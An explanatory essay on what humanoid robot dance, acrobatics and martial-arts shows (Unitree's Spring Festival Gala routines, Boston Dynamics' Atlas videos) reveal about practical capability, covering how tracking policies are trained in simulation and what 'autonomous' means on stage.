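# What humanoid dance, acrobatics and martial-arts demonstrations reveal about robot capability

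## The demonstrations and the question they raise

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped like the human body, with a trunk, two arms and, in most models, two legs. Since at least 2017, companies that make these robots have shown them jumping, dancing, doing flips and, more recently, fighting with swords and staffs. These demonstrations draw very large audiences, and many viewers come away thinking that robots will soon do human work.

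One of the most watched demonstrations aired on 16 February 2026 during the Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that China's state broadcaster stages for the eve of the Lunar New Year. More than a dozen humanoids from Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, swung swords, poles and nunchucks close to child performers, according to The Standard's *China's humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime*. The children came from a martial-arts school in Henan province. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) lists stick fighting, "drunken boxing" and consecutive one-legged backflips among the moves. At the end, a robot playing a "Sword Grandmaster" took a young martial artist by the hand, and the two gave the fist-and-palm salute. None of the robots fell, as The Irish Times' *China's robots can dance. What else can they do?* noted. CGTN, the state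 broadcaster's international channel, claimed more than 23 billion views for the Gala across all platforms, according to Ngo (2026), *China's humanoid robots leap from stumbles to kung fu flips*. That figure counts views of the whole Gala, so it can't be used as a count of the people who watched the robots.

What can a viewer conclude from such a performance about the robot's ability to do practical work? If the performer were a person, the viewer could conclude a great deal. Someone who can vault a table with a sword in hand can also carry a tray, open a door and learn to stack shelves, because people learn everyday skills long before acrobatic ones. Whether the same inference holds for a robot depends on several things a viewer cannot tell from the video: how the robot acquired the routine, what it senses while it moves, how often it would succeed if it tried again, how strong and dexterous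 it is, and whether skill at flips helps it with other tasks.

These demonstrations are videos or live shows in which a robot performs something its makers chose and prepared in advance. The Gala robots performed without remote control, as the technology newsletter Understanding AI (2026) notes, but their makers had trained them on the routine beforehand.

### Five performances, 2017 to 2026

- 16 November 2017. Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, released a one-minute video in which its humanoid Atlas hopped between boxes and then did a backflip, as John (2017), in *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Can Do Backflips Now*, reported; Digital Trends' *Watch this human-sized robot perform a perfect backflip* gives the title, "What's New, Atlas?" This Atlas ran on batteries and stood about 5 feet (1.5 metres) tall at about 165 pounds (75 kilograms), according to WGBH's *Backflipping Robot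 Is a Giant Leap for Robot Kind* (2017).
- 29 December 2020. In "Do You Love Me", also from Boston Dynamics, two Atlas robots danced the twist and the mashed potato beside Spot, a four-legged robot, and Handle, a wheeled one meant for warehouses, as WBUR's *Robots With Rhythm* (2020) described. A week later the video had nearly 24 million views, by the count in IEEE Spectrum's *How Boston Dynamics Taught Its Robots to Dance*.
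- 28 January 2025. Sixteen Unitree H1 humanoids danced a folk dance from north-east China with sixteen human dancers at the Spring Festival Gala, twirling and throwing handkerchiefs, in an act that CGTN's *Tradition meets tech* (2025) names as "Yangge Bot". The robots had no fingers at work in the trick: Zhao (2025), in *Behind China's humanoid robot dance*, quotes Unitree's explanation that one motor at the end of each arm kept the cloth spinning while another threw it out and drew it back.
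- 16 February 2026. Unitree's G1 and H2 humanoids performed the martial-arts routine "WuBOT" at the next year's Gala. Unitree's *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), a press release, claims several world firsts for it, among them a launched somersault more than 3 metres high and group movement at up to 4 metres per second.
- 22 September 2026. Eight Unitree robots danced with a street-dance crew from Chengdu in the final of the television contest *America's Got Talent*. Some were G1 humanoids, which knelt, rolled and did front flips, and some were the G1-W, a version on wheeled legs that made sliding turns, according to Li and Li (2026), in *As humanoid robots grow more capable, what sets human performers apart?*.

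Eight G1 robots and one human dancer, Wu Yufei, passed an audition for *America's Got Talent* that aired in early June (Chow, 2026, *US public cheers dancing Unitree robots while Congress looks to ban them*). By the quarter-final on 8 September, the robots were doing martial arts with several human dancers, and one judge's vote sent the act straight to the final (Xinhua, 2026, *How Chinese robot dancers find their rhythm on American TV show*). The day after the final performance, viewers' votes left the act outside the top five of the ten remaining acts (Swift, 2026, *America's Got Talent Season 21 Winner Revealed*).

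Boston Dynamics filmed its two performances itself and could reshoot them as often as it liked. The 2026 Gala and the talent-show final were broadcast live, so viewers would have seen any fall. The movements have also changed. Even Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls the 2025 dance "somewhat stiff" in *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026).

### How such a robot is put together

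The word "humanoid" describes a robot's body, not its intelligence. These bodies vary considerably in size. According to Zhao, the H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, while the G1 is 1.27 metres tall, roughly the height of an eight-year-old, and weighs about 35 kilograms.

A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move. An elbow that only bends and straightens has one. A human shoulder has three, because the arm can swing forward, lift sideways and twist about its own length. Robot designers usually reproduce this with three simple hinges in a row, each with its own motor, so a robot has roughly as many degrees of freedom as motors. Fingers add many more, and many humanoids that perform on stage don't have them.

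Motors turn the joints, and torque measures how hard they turn them. It equals the force multiplied by its distance from the axis. To hold a 2-kilogram bag at the end of a straight arm 0.6 metres long, a shoulder must supply about 2 × 9.8 × 0.6, or nearly 12 newton-metres, plus the torque needed to support the arm itself. A jump requires large torques at the knees and hips while those joints are moving fast, which is harder for a motor than holding still. Some robots, including the 2017 Atlas, use pressurised fluid instead of electric motors.

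Balance is difficult because no motor acts directly on the robot's position in the room or the tilt of its body. The robot can change these only by pushing against the floor or another surface. If it played back a fixed list of motor commands, a small slip of one foot would soon make it fall. It therefore needs a controller, a program that reads the robot's sensors and sets the command for every motor many times a second. When the controller uses each reading to correct the robot's posture, engineers call this closed-loop balance.

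Most of the readings a robot needs for balance are about its own body: the angles and speeds of its joints, and the orientation and acceleration of its trunk. This sense is called proprioception, and a dancer with closed eyes relies on it too. It gives no information about a cup on a table, or whether the table is there. For that, a robot needs task perception, which means sensing the objects, people and places that matter to a job and acting on what it senses.

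Engineers can write a controller by hand, from equations for how the body moves. Boston Dynamics did so for its 2020 dance; Aaron Saunders, then the company's vice-president of engineering, told IEEE Spectrum that Atlas was not using a learning controller. Engineers can also train a controller through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Robots fall constantly early in training, and falls damage them, so training usually takes place in simulation, a computer model of the robot, the floor and the forces between them, where thousands of copies can practise at once without damage. Boston Dynamics' engineers also used simulation, without any learning, to try out dance steps with a choreographer. When a robot is trained to dance or flip, the score typically rewards staying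 close to a reference motion, a recorded or designed movement that the robot is to reproduce.

### What counts as useful labour

When people ask whether robots will soon do human work, they mean useful labour, which is work on objects or for people, in places not prepared for the robot, done quickly, reliably and cheaply enough that someone would pay for it. A performance can meet one part of that definition and miss the others, so it helps to consider each part separately.

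Understanding AI describes packing boxes, hammering nails and flipping hamburgers as typical physical work. All of these tasks consist of manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects, mostly with the hands. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a hand closes on them. The Gala robots did handle objects, and Unitree credits its newly developed hands with gripping the weapons firmly and switching quickly between them. But a staff keeps its shape throughout the routine, and the job is finished when the music stops, regardless of the staff's final position or state.

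On a stage, the makers know the dimensions in advance and everyone present has rehearsed. Even so, Zhao mentions that the team behind the 2025 dance had to deal with gaps in the stage floor. A kitchen or a hospital ward is different every morning, and the people in it have not rehearsed with the robot. Some workplaces fall in between. In May 2026 a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute for couriers. The robot was doing real work, but Galbot had to train it again for every new product the warehouse stocked.

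Speed is the easiest thing to hide in an edited video. The Galbot robot took around 40 seconds per box, or about 90 boxes an hour. Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast.

A success rate expresses reliability as the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions, but it means little without the number of attempts. A robot that handles 90 boxes an hour and succeeds 99 times in 100 still drops or misplaces almost one box every hour, and somebody has to correct the mistake. A robot must also run for hours without breaking down and be safe for the people around it.

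Finally, the price of the machine is only part of its cost. According to Zhao, Unitree's first H1 robots sold for about 650,000 yuan (around $90,000) each in 2023, and the G1 started at 99,000 yuan the following year. An employer would add the cost of training the robot for the job, repairing it, and paying the person who steps in when it fails, then divide the total by the work done.

### How people have read the performances

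Some observers take the shows as an early sign of general physical ability. Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said after the 2026 Gala that people "should absolutely be taking these robots seriously", and that as the machines push physical limits it becomes apparent that they can reach human-level and, in time, superhuman actions. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thought the flips and weapon handling showed strong potential for physically demanding jobs that require delicate use of tools. Ngo reports both opinions along with the analysts' reservations. Su wants proof that robots are reliable in complex, crowded places before they take on care or housework, and Knuhtsen expects the next phase to depend on reasoning, longer tasks and the ability to combine actions to complete a chore.

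Robot makers tend to make similar claims. Saunders told IEEE Spectrum that many kinds of robots, whatever their job, depend on the agility, balance and perception that dance and parkour train. Unitree, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says the Gala routine lays a "solid foundation" for applications in complex scenarios. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes the routine as a test of Chinese engineering in precise movement and safety near children.

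Others think the performances show only how good the robots' bodies and balance are. Georg Stieler, who heads robotics and automation at the consultancy Stieler Technology and Marketing, told reporters that the dances involve "very little environmental perception" and amount to imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying examples, plus a controller that keeps it upright. He thinks they reveal little about whether robots would be reliable in unstructured surroundings, as factory work would require. He does see the show as evidence that Chinese firms can run large numbers of near-identical humanoids in step, with stable gaits and consistent joints. Geopolitechs, though enthusiastic about the routine, likewise says that it mainly showed advances in hardware and balance control. Even Unitree sometimes makes similarly modest claims. Its marketing manager, Xie Shiyu, said the talent-show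 act was meant to let people know how stable the robots now are and where their athletic limits lie, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese Robots, Human Partner Dance Their Way To America's Got Talent Finale* (2026).

Some observers doubt that the demonstrations reveal much about useful capability. Understanding AI writes that the Unitree dances "don't tell us all that much" about the capacity to do useful work. The Irish Times cites several experts who suggest viewing the Gala with state propaganda in mind. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, says in the article that Beijing uses such shows to "dazzle" audiences at home and abroad, because televised robots are visible to the general public in a way that industrial equipment is not. He still thinks China can claim to be ahead of the United States in humanoids, especially in scaling up production. Doubts about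 the demonstrations' usefulness date back to the first of the five performances, Atlas's backflip in 2017. The next morning, WGBH asked in what natural disaster a robot would ever need to do a backflip.

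## How a dance or a flip is put on a robot

Engineers make most recent humanoid dances and flips in a fairly standard way. They record a person moving, convert the recording to suit the robot's body, train a controller in simulation to reproduce it, and copy the controller onto the robot. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) is a good worked example because it describes doing this with a Unitree G1 and reports the failures.

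Shehata, who works at the Tokyo company Arithmer, chose Awa Odori, a festival dance from Tokushima in western Japan. The dance is hard for a robot because the raised arms lift the centre of mass, the dancer often stands on one leg, and the 43-second routine is long enough for small errors to build up into a fall.

### From a person to a reference motion

According to Boston Dynamics' *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move*, the starting recording can come from video, from a person controlling the robot remotely, or from motion capture, which measures a performer's movements directly. The company used optical motion capture to record a football move for Atlas. Shehata used a much cheaper source, a public instructional video of a professional dancer filmed with one camera. The program PromptHMR estimated the dancer's three-dimensional posture in each frame, which gave 1,032 usable frames, or 43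 seconds at 24 frames per second. A clip of the men's version of the dance failed at this stage because parts of the dancer's body were hidden from the camera and the program lost track of them.

The next step is retargeting, which converts a human movement to a robot with different proportions and joints. The G1 in this project has 29 motorised joints, with six in each leg, three in the waist and seven in each arm. A second program, GMR, calculated joint angles that give the robot a posture similar to the dancer's while keeping its feet on the ground and every joint within its range. The result is a table with one row per frame. Each row has 36 numbers, of which three give the position of the robot's body, four give its orientation and 29 give the joint angles. After interpolation to 50 rows per second, the whole dance takes up 2,148 rows.

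Retargeting does not account for forces. A real G1 that just moved its joints through the angles in the table would probably fall, because its weight is distributed differently from a person's, so it has to learn to balance through training.

### Training a network to follow the motion

The controller in this kind of work is a tracking policy, a neural network trained to make the robot follow the reference motion. Shehata trained one with the method from *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), using 2,048 simulated copies of the robot on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 5070 with 12 gigabytes of memory.

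Each copy practises for up to ten seconds, starting from a randomly chosen moment of the dance, so the network doesn't have to master the opening before practising the end. If the trunk, a hand or a foot strays too far from the reference, the attempt stops early. The program also devotes more attempts to the parts where the copies fail most often. When Liao and colleagues switched this feature off, the network still couldn't complete three long routines after 30,000 rounds of training, stalling on a cartwheel, a jumping spin and a balance. With it on, the network could complete each routine within 10,000 rounds.

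At every step the simulation scores the copy with a formula of this kind:

reward = sum of w × exp(−error² / σ²), minus penalties

The error is the difference between the robot and the reference in one respect, w is the term's weight, and σ sets the term's error tolerance. Shehata's training used six such terms.

| What the term compares with the reference | Weight w | Tolerance σ |
|---|---|---|
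| Position of the trunk in the room | 0.5 | 0.3 m |
| Orientation of the trunk | 0.5 | 0.4 radians (about 23°) |
| Positions of selected body parts | 1 | 0.3 m |
| Orientations of those parts | 1 | 0.4 radians |
| Speeds of those parts | 1 | 1 m/s |
| Turning speeds of those parts | 1 | 3.14 radians/s |

For the last four terms, the program averages the squared error over the selected parts. Before comparing the parts' positions and orientations, it moves the reference to where the robot is standing and turns it to face the same way. A robot that has drifted half a metre can therefore still score well on posture. The penalties are for abrupt changes between successive commands, joints close to their limits, and unwanted contact such as an arm hitting the body.

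If the trunk is 0.10 metres from its reference position, the squared error divided by σ² in the first term is 0.01 / 0.09, or 0.111, and exp(−0.111) is 0.895. Multiplied by the weight of 0.5, that gives 0.447, close to the 0.44 in Shehata's logs for the policy behind the longest performance. The term falls to 0.18 at 0.30 metres and to 0.02 at 0.53 metres. Small departures from the reference reduce the reward only slightly, which matters because the robot often has to depart from it to stay upright. The same policy scored between 0.88 and 0.96 on each of the four body-part terms, and its total reward after penalties was about 4.5 out of a possible 5. None of the terms measures expression or whether a spectator would enjoy the dance.

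A simulation never matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the physics at random during training. The network then learns to cope with a range of conditions that should include the real one. Shehata varied the friction of the floor, the weight of each body part by up to 15 per cent, the stiffness of the motors by up to 20 per cent and the position of the centre of mass by up to 8 centimetres, and also pushed the simulated robots every three to six seconds. An early run with wider ranges performed worse, and Shehata discarded it.

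The first 30,000 rounds of training contained about 1.5 billion control steps, equivalent to roughly 340 days of continuous practice by one robot. At the speeds Shehata reports, the graphics card would have taken about nine hours to run them. Training from scratch took several nights in all, while adapting an existing policy to an edited version of the dance took one and a half to two hours.

### What the robot computes while it dances

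After training, the software packs the network into a file, which the engineer copies to the computer on the robot. The network then runs 50 times a second, taking in 160 numbers and putting out 29. The inputs that Liao and colleagues list add up to exactly that total for a robot with 29 joints:

- 58 numbers give the joint angles and joint speeds in the reference at that moment.
- 9 numbers compare the trunk's actual position and orientation with the reference.
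- 6 numbers describe how fast the robot's body is moving and turning.
- 58 numbers give the measured angles and speeds of the joints.
- 29 numbers repeat the network's previous output.

No input describes the music, the audience or any object. Nearly everything the robot senses here is proprioception.

Each of the 29 outputs sets a target angle for one joint. The motor then applies a torque equal to the joint's stiffness times the gap between the target and actual angles, minus a damping term that grows with the joint's speed. Some of the G1's leg joints had a stiffness of about 99 newton-metres per radian during the dance. If the target is 0.3 radians ahead of one of these joints, the motor applies about 30 newton-metres before damping. If the robot has tilted slightly and the gap is 0.2 radians, the same target produces only about 20, though the network senses the tilt and will probably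 choose another target. Liao and colleagues treat the targets as a means of producing torque, and let the network set targets beyond a joint's physical range.

The robot therefore does more than play back a recording. The recording holds body poses, and the network computes the motor commands while the robot dances. It computes about 2,100 sets during the 43 seconds, each from the sensor readings of that moment. In a later, longer performance, Shehata's robot occasionally lost its balance and caught itself, which a fixed list of commands could not have done.

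It is also wrong to say that the robot has learned to dance, because the network can perform only the dance it was trained on. Shehata writes that the reference is "baked into the trained policy" and that the network is "not a general dance machine that reads motions at runtime". Although 58 of the inputs come from the reference, Liao and colleagues include them only to show the network how far through the motion it is, and a network trained on a single dance has never received values from any other. The exported policy carries its own reference, and a counter steps through it row by row to the end. To change one arm movement, a choreographer would have to edit the reference table and train the network again.

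### Eleven versions of one dance

Shehata trained the first version on 2 July 2026 and the last on 16 July. Each version was meant to change one thing, and each was deployed on the real robot.

| Version | What changed | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original retargeted dance | Fell after about ten seconds |
| 2 | Better ranges for the random physics | Finished twice on a foam mat, with a person steadying it |
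| 3 | Simulated errors in the robot's estimate of its own position | Danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope, then fell |
| 4 | Smaller movements | Finished, but was visibly unstable |
| 5 | Smaller movements, danced on the spot | Finished the 43 seconds three times in a row without a rope |
| 6 | Added an ending, for 46 seconds in total | Finished and switched to its walking controller with no human contact |
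| 7 | Simulated the weight of newly fitted hands | Passed a trial under a protective crane |
| 8 and 9 | Repeated part of the dance to fill nine to ten minutes | Danced for several minutes without a rope, with some drift in its stance |
| 10 and 11 | Revised the long version | Danced continuously for 9.7 minutes without a rope |

Some of these successes need qualifying. The trial log for version 5 records three full completions and no falls, although the robot fell at the abrupt end of the routine and someone caught it by hand. By then Shehata had also made the dance easier by reducing the leg movements, by factors of 0.5 and 0.3, and fixing the robot to one spot. The arm movements, which give Awa Odori its character, were left unchanged. The 9.7-minute performance repeats the main part of the dance sixteen times, with one beginning and one ending. In the later versions the robot wore dexterous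 hands but did not use the fingers.

Version 3 addressed drift in the robot's estimate of its position. Without cameras in the room to measure where it is, the robot has to rely on its own sensors, and the estimate becomes less accurate over time. Version 2 moved sideways to correct errors that existed only in the estimate. For version 3, Shehata gave each simulated attempt a false position, off by up to 15 centimetres, so that the network would rely less on the estimate. The total score in simulation fell from 40 to 35, mainly because the trunk was now half a metre from the reference on average, but the robot stayed up for much longer, so a higher score in simulation doesn't guarantee a better performance on the floor.

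The most awkward failure came from the exported file, which holds the stiffness and damping of every joint as well as the network. Under certain conditions the training software wrote wrong values into it, and the robot trembled, veered and fell with no error message. Shehata found that settings altered by the random physics had been saved to the file, and wrote a check that detects a corrupted file before it reaches the robot.

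Every version still fails on soft foam flooring, which the training never simulated. In recordings from October 2026, the robot ended the 9.7-minute routine about 1.5 metres behind where it had started. Shehata suspects that training the later versions without the false positions contributes to this drift. The same policy drifted less in July, perhaps because the robot's calibration has since changed. Starting the dance from the manufacturer's walking controller also leaves the motors without torque for 45 to 140 milliseconds, during which the knees sag by three to five degrees.

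Each version had a handful of trials on the same floor, as Shehata acknowledges. Those trials are enough to show that version 5 was better than version 1, which fell within seconds, but they give little indication of how often version 10 would fall in a hundred performances. There is also no accepted measure of how well a robot dances Awa Odori. Shehata suggests asking people who practise the dance.

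### How Boston Dynamics did it without learning

The Atlas dance of 2020 also combined a prepared movement with live correction, though people wrote the controller. The choreographer, Monica Thomas, recalls in Dance Magazine's *Meet the Choreographer Behind Those Dancing Robots* that she made up the steps by dancing them herself, then hired dancers to perform them together and gave the company a video. Whole sections changed after that. During the trials in simulation, engineers told the dancers which steps looked easy, hard or frightening, Saunders said in the IEEE Spectrum interview. The ballet turns took the most attempts, because they were the least like the running and leaping Atlas already did.

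The engineers turned the agreed steps into robot motions through trajectory optimisation, in which a program searches for body movements that produce the desired step within the motors' limits. Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* describes the result for the company's obstacle-course routines as a library of templates. A second program, called a model-predictive controller, adapts these templates while the robot moves. It uses equations for the robot's body to predict the next moments of motion, works out the best forces to apply now, then repeats the calculation with new sensor readings. It can change posture, force and timing if a foot slips. It can also handle moderate changes in the surroundings, so a template for jumping off a 40-centimetre platform also works for a 52-centimetre one.

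The Robot Report puts the whole Boston Dynamics dance project at a year and a half, against about two weeks for Shehata's eleven versions. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage, because Boston Dynamics was also upgrading Atlas's hardware to give it more power and coordinating several robots, whereas Shehata used a commercial robot and free software written by others. By the end, though, the Boston Dynamics team could add a ballet move in one day.

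Boston Dynamics has since moved to the newer method. *Walk, Run, Crawl, RL Fun* shows Atlas performing movements learned through reinforcement learning, with human motion capture and animation as references. The company's research partner, the RAI Institute, describes the process in *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025). Training a policy for each manoeuvre takes data from about 150 million simulator runs, and the policy then works on the real robot without further training.

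### One policy for many motions

Training a new network for every dance is inconvenient, so researchers have been trying to use a single network for many motions. Training one network on hundreds of motions at once tends to work badly, because what it learns for a backflip interferes with what it learns for a slow balance, and it ends up making cautious movements that suit neither.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, avoided this by first training a separate specialist network for each motion. They then let a single larger network control the simulated robot and trained it to give the same command that the specialist for that motion would have given in each situation it reached. This is called distillation. Finally, they trained a small additional network to correct the large one's commands, in a simulation with harder disturbances, small steps in the floor and more realistic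 motor limits.

On a library that included about 60 extreme motions, the combined policy completed 98.5 per cent of its simulated attempts. A network of matched size trained on everything at once completed 83 per cent. The policy runs 50 times a second on the G1's own computer, and on the real robot it completed most of 157 attempts at flips, handsprings, breakdancing and martial-arts moves. Two members of the team work at Unitree, and the company's Gala routines may have relied on something similar, but the experiments tested a research system.

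Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid-GPT*, went further and tested dances that their network had never practised. They built up 2 billion frames of human motion for the G1, partly by speeding up and slowing down each clip, which enlarged the collection about fivefold. A program sorted the clips into roughly 300 groups of similar movements, and the researchers trained a specialist for each group. They then distilled the specialists into one Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It bases each command on the robot's recent states as well as its present one.

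In simulation, the largest version could follow 92.6 per cent of unfamiliar motions without falling. On a real G1, a mid-sized version performed four dances it had not been trained on, with an average error of about five to six degrees per joint. Such a policy has learned to follow a wide range of human movement rather than a single trajectory, so a new dance may need a new recording but no new training.

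But someone must still supply the reference motion. OmniXtreme receives target joint angles and speeds from the reference at every step, and Humanoid-GPT receives a target pose. The pose can come from a stored dance or, in some of Qi and colleagues' tests, from a live actor whose movements the software converted to the robot's joints in real time. The network computes how to reach the pose without falling, but it does not choose the pose. The training also teaches it little about the things a worker would touch or climb. Qi and colleagues removed clips of people sitting on chairs, climbing stairs or otherwise interacting with objects, because the simulated robots practise on an empty floor.

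## What "autonomous" means when a robot performs

Unitree calls its 2026 Gala routine "the world's first fully autonomous humanoid robot cluster martial arts performance", where a cluster is a group of robots that one system coordinates. Gizmodo noted in *Chinese Kung-Fu Robots Put Western Efforts to Shame* that "autonomous" could mean anything from robots that invented their own martial arts to robots whose every movement people had programmed or recorded, as long as nobody controlled them remotely during the show. Shehata's Awa Odori robot would count as autonomous in the second sense, because people had set every step beforehand but nobody steered it during the performance.

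### Four questions instead of one word

It is clearer to drop the word and ask four questions about a performance.

- Who chose the movements? People may have chosen all of them in advance. A person may choose them live, with a controller or by moving their own body. Or software on the robot may choose them during the performance, depending on what it senses.
- What corrects the robot's balance? Usually a program on the robot does. A rope, a crane or a helper's hands can do part of the work, and a robot on a wide wheeled base needs much less correction than one on two feet.
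- What does the robot sense beyond its own body? It may sense nothing, or only its position in the room, or particular objects and people. Only sensing that changes the robot's movements counts. A camera that merely records the show doesn't help the robot perform.
- Is a person steering? Perhaps nobody is. Somebody may be sending occasional commands, such as "turn left" or "punch", or may be controlling the arms and hands continuously.

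The answers vary independently, except that in practice a person can hardly do the balancing. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and in that time Shehata's network issued ten sets of joint targets. So even a humanoid steered remotely normally keeps itself upright.

| Performance | Who chose the movements | What corrected balance | What the robot sensed beyond its body | Whether a person steered |
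|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shehata's Awa Odori | People, beforehand | Network on the robot | Nothing | No |
| Live-actor tests of Humanoid-GPT | An actor, live | Network | Nothing | Yes, with the actor's own body |
| Waltz by a research robot from San Diego | Its partner, live | Network | The partner's movements | Only by dancing |
| Tesla's Optimus bartenders, October 2024 | Operators, live, according to press reports | Probably a program on the robot | Unclear | Yes, according to press reports |
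| Robot boxing in Hangzhou, May 2025 | Operators, live | Program on the robot | Unclear | Yes |

The waltzing robot is the hardest of these to classify. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, trained a model called ExBody2 on recordings of human movement and put it on Unitree robots. A second model used the robot's cameras to read the movements of a person in front of it, and the robot repeated them about a second later, according to Popular Science's *Humanoid robot learns to Waltz with the grace of … a robot*. The robot can sense another person and move in response, which most dancing robots can't do. But its partner is also, in effect, its operator. A robot can also copy someone's posture without knowing where their feet are. In December 2025 a Unitree G1 that was copying a person's movements live kicked an engineer, according to *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally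 Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), a machine-written summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. If that account is right, the robot copied the kick correctly but either didn't sense the engineer or had no instruction to avoid him.

At a Tesla event in California in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests. Press reports soon afterwards said that people were operating the robots remotely. Serving drinks requires task perception, such as noticing the cup, the tap and the guest, and according to these reports the operators supplied much of it. The event still demonstrated the robots' hands and the remote-control link, but it gave no evidence that software could have found the cup. In a later video, an Optimus raised its hand as if to take off a headset it wasn't wearing. Viewers suspected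 that an operator had removed a real headset without disconnecting first. Geopolitechs presents this explanation as speculation, and the gesture alone can't confirm it.

Robot boxing can mislead viewers in a similar way. A robot that dodges and counters an unpredictable opponent seems to be choosing its own moves, but when Unitree G1s boxed on Chinese television in May 2025, human operators chose the punches and kicks while each robot kept its own balance. Some organisers mark the difference, as Beijing's humanoid half-marathon does by treating remotely controlled robots separately. At other events spectators have to guess. In 2025 a Unitree H1 at a lantern festival in Taishan, in southern China, appeared to lunge at an elderly woman behind the barrier, and people argued online about whether it had attacked her or tripped. ScienceAlert noted that the argument mostly overlooked how often people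 control such machines remotely.

### What Unitree says about the Gala routine

More than twenty robots crossed one another's paths in the Gala routine, with children on the same stage, so each robot had to avoid the others, which a robot dancing alone doesn't have to do. In the 2025 dance, the robots walked slowly between formations. In 2026 they ran, as KrASIA's *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?* describes. At their top speed of 4 metres per second, they covered 40 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A G1 that drifted as Shehata's did would have run into its neighbours.

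Unitree says it solved this with a new way of estimating each robot's position. Hundreds of times a second, the software combines proprioception with readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser light. According to Unitree, this keeps the estimate accurate through flips, when older methods tend to lose track. The company also adapted a pre-trained general movement model so the robots could shift position while performing martial-arts moves. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves during Lunar New Year* (2026), which draws on a technical post from the company, adds that a separate model for fast running made the robots follow target positions. A central system kept them synchronised to within milliseconds.

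Together, these descriptions suggest that each robot had an assigned position on the stage at a given moment. The lidar and body sensors estimated how far the robot was from that position, and the controller moved it there while the arms continued the routine. If a flip carried the robot 20 centimetres too far, it could correct the error over the next few steps. KrASIA likewise reports that the robots returned to formation without manual intervention. This independence is narrow, but it is real and useful, because nobody could have made these corrections by hand for twenty robots at once.

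### Four answers for the Gala routine

People chose the movements. Lian Yingying of Unitree said in an interview with the state broadcaster, reproduced in English by Geopolitechs, that her team had tuned them to match the music, the human performers and the changing stage, sometimes to a tenth of a second. Even an apparent mistake was deliberate. During a mock duel, one robot collapsed as if drunk and then sprang up again, and the director, Chi Yuhan, said the team got the idea from footage of a robot falling in rehearsal.

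Software may have helped to compose the routine before the show. A Unitree engineer told China's Global Times that the company's system automates the whole process, from arranging movements and designing formations to coordinating the robots live (陈, 杨 and 马, 2026, *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活*). Live Science also mentions choreography that AI helped to plan. Neither account describes robots inventing moves on stage, and they could hardly have done so while sparring with children who had rehearsed a fixed sequence.

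Programs on the robots almost certainly corrected their balance, as the company says and the broadcast suggests. Xiong, in *The Kung Fu of Machines*, translates an analysis by a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, who noticed that the robots took off together in the opening backflip, landed at different moments and were back in unison by the next move. Fixed motor commands could not have corrected those differences. The user also concludes that each robot watched the others and aligned itself with them, but the robots could have regained unison without doing so. If every robot follows the same clock, one that lands late only has to catch up with its own reference motion to be back in time with the others.

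Before the show, people also took steps to help the robots keep their balance. The robots wore non-slip shoes, which Xiong's source presents as the robots' ability to adapt, although somebody must have chosen and fitted them. Xiong describes the floor as very slippery glass, while Geopolitechs lists a flat, high-friction floor among the advantages of performing on a stage. For the highest flips, the robots took off from a custom-built launching platform.

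It is harder to establish what the robots sensed beyond their own bodies. If Unitree's account is accurate, they sensed the stage to locate themselves on it. Xiong's source believes they also watched the children, and cites two moments in the broadcast. In one, a robot extends its staff towards a child just before a chopping stroke, as if to measure the distance. In the other, two children dive over two staffs, one of them jumps too low, and the robot in front of him lowers its staff faster and further than the other robot does. The source concludes that the robots understood the purpose of each movement and could correct one that went wrong.

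Both moments have more ordinary explanations. Human martial artists measure distance with a weapon in the same way, as the analysis mentions, so a choreographer or a motion-capture performer could have put the gesture into the reference motion. Two robots can hold their staffs at different heights because they are correcting their balance differently, or because the choreography gave them different movements. One broadcast isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. To test the idea, the team would have to send a child, or preferably a padded dummy, over low in front of each robot several times and see whether the staff drops each time. Unitree's press release and its engineer's comments to Global Times describe sensing the stage and handling the weapons, but not detecting a person and changing a stroke. The children most likely stayed safe because they had rehearsed and knew where the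 robots would be, but this is an inference.

Unitree and Understanding AI both say that nobody steered the robots. Gizmodo noted that the South China Morning Post had quoted the company's claim without any apparent attempt to verify it, which leaves the public with Unitree's word. Geopolitechs raises the possibility of remote control but offers no evidence for it. Continuous human control of twenty robots moving in unison is very unlikely, because small differences between the operators' reactions would show. It would be quite normal for one person to start the routine and another to stand ready to stop it, and neither would contradict the company's claim as most engineers would understand it.

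Outside experts mostly took the routine to be prepared in advance. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute for the electronics industry, told Global Times that a robot in an unfamiliar home or shopping centre would have to break spoken instructions into steps on the spot rather than follow pre-arranged movements. Liu (2026) writes in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* that the robots have progressed from being able to move to being stable, and adds that the stage is a controlled environment.

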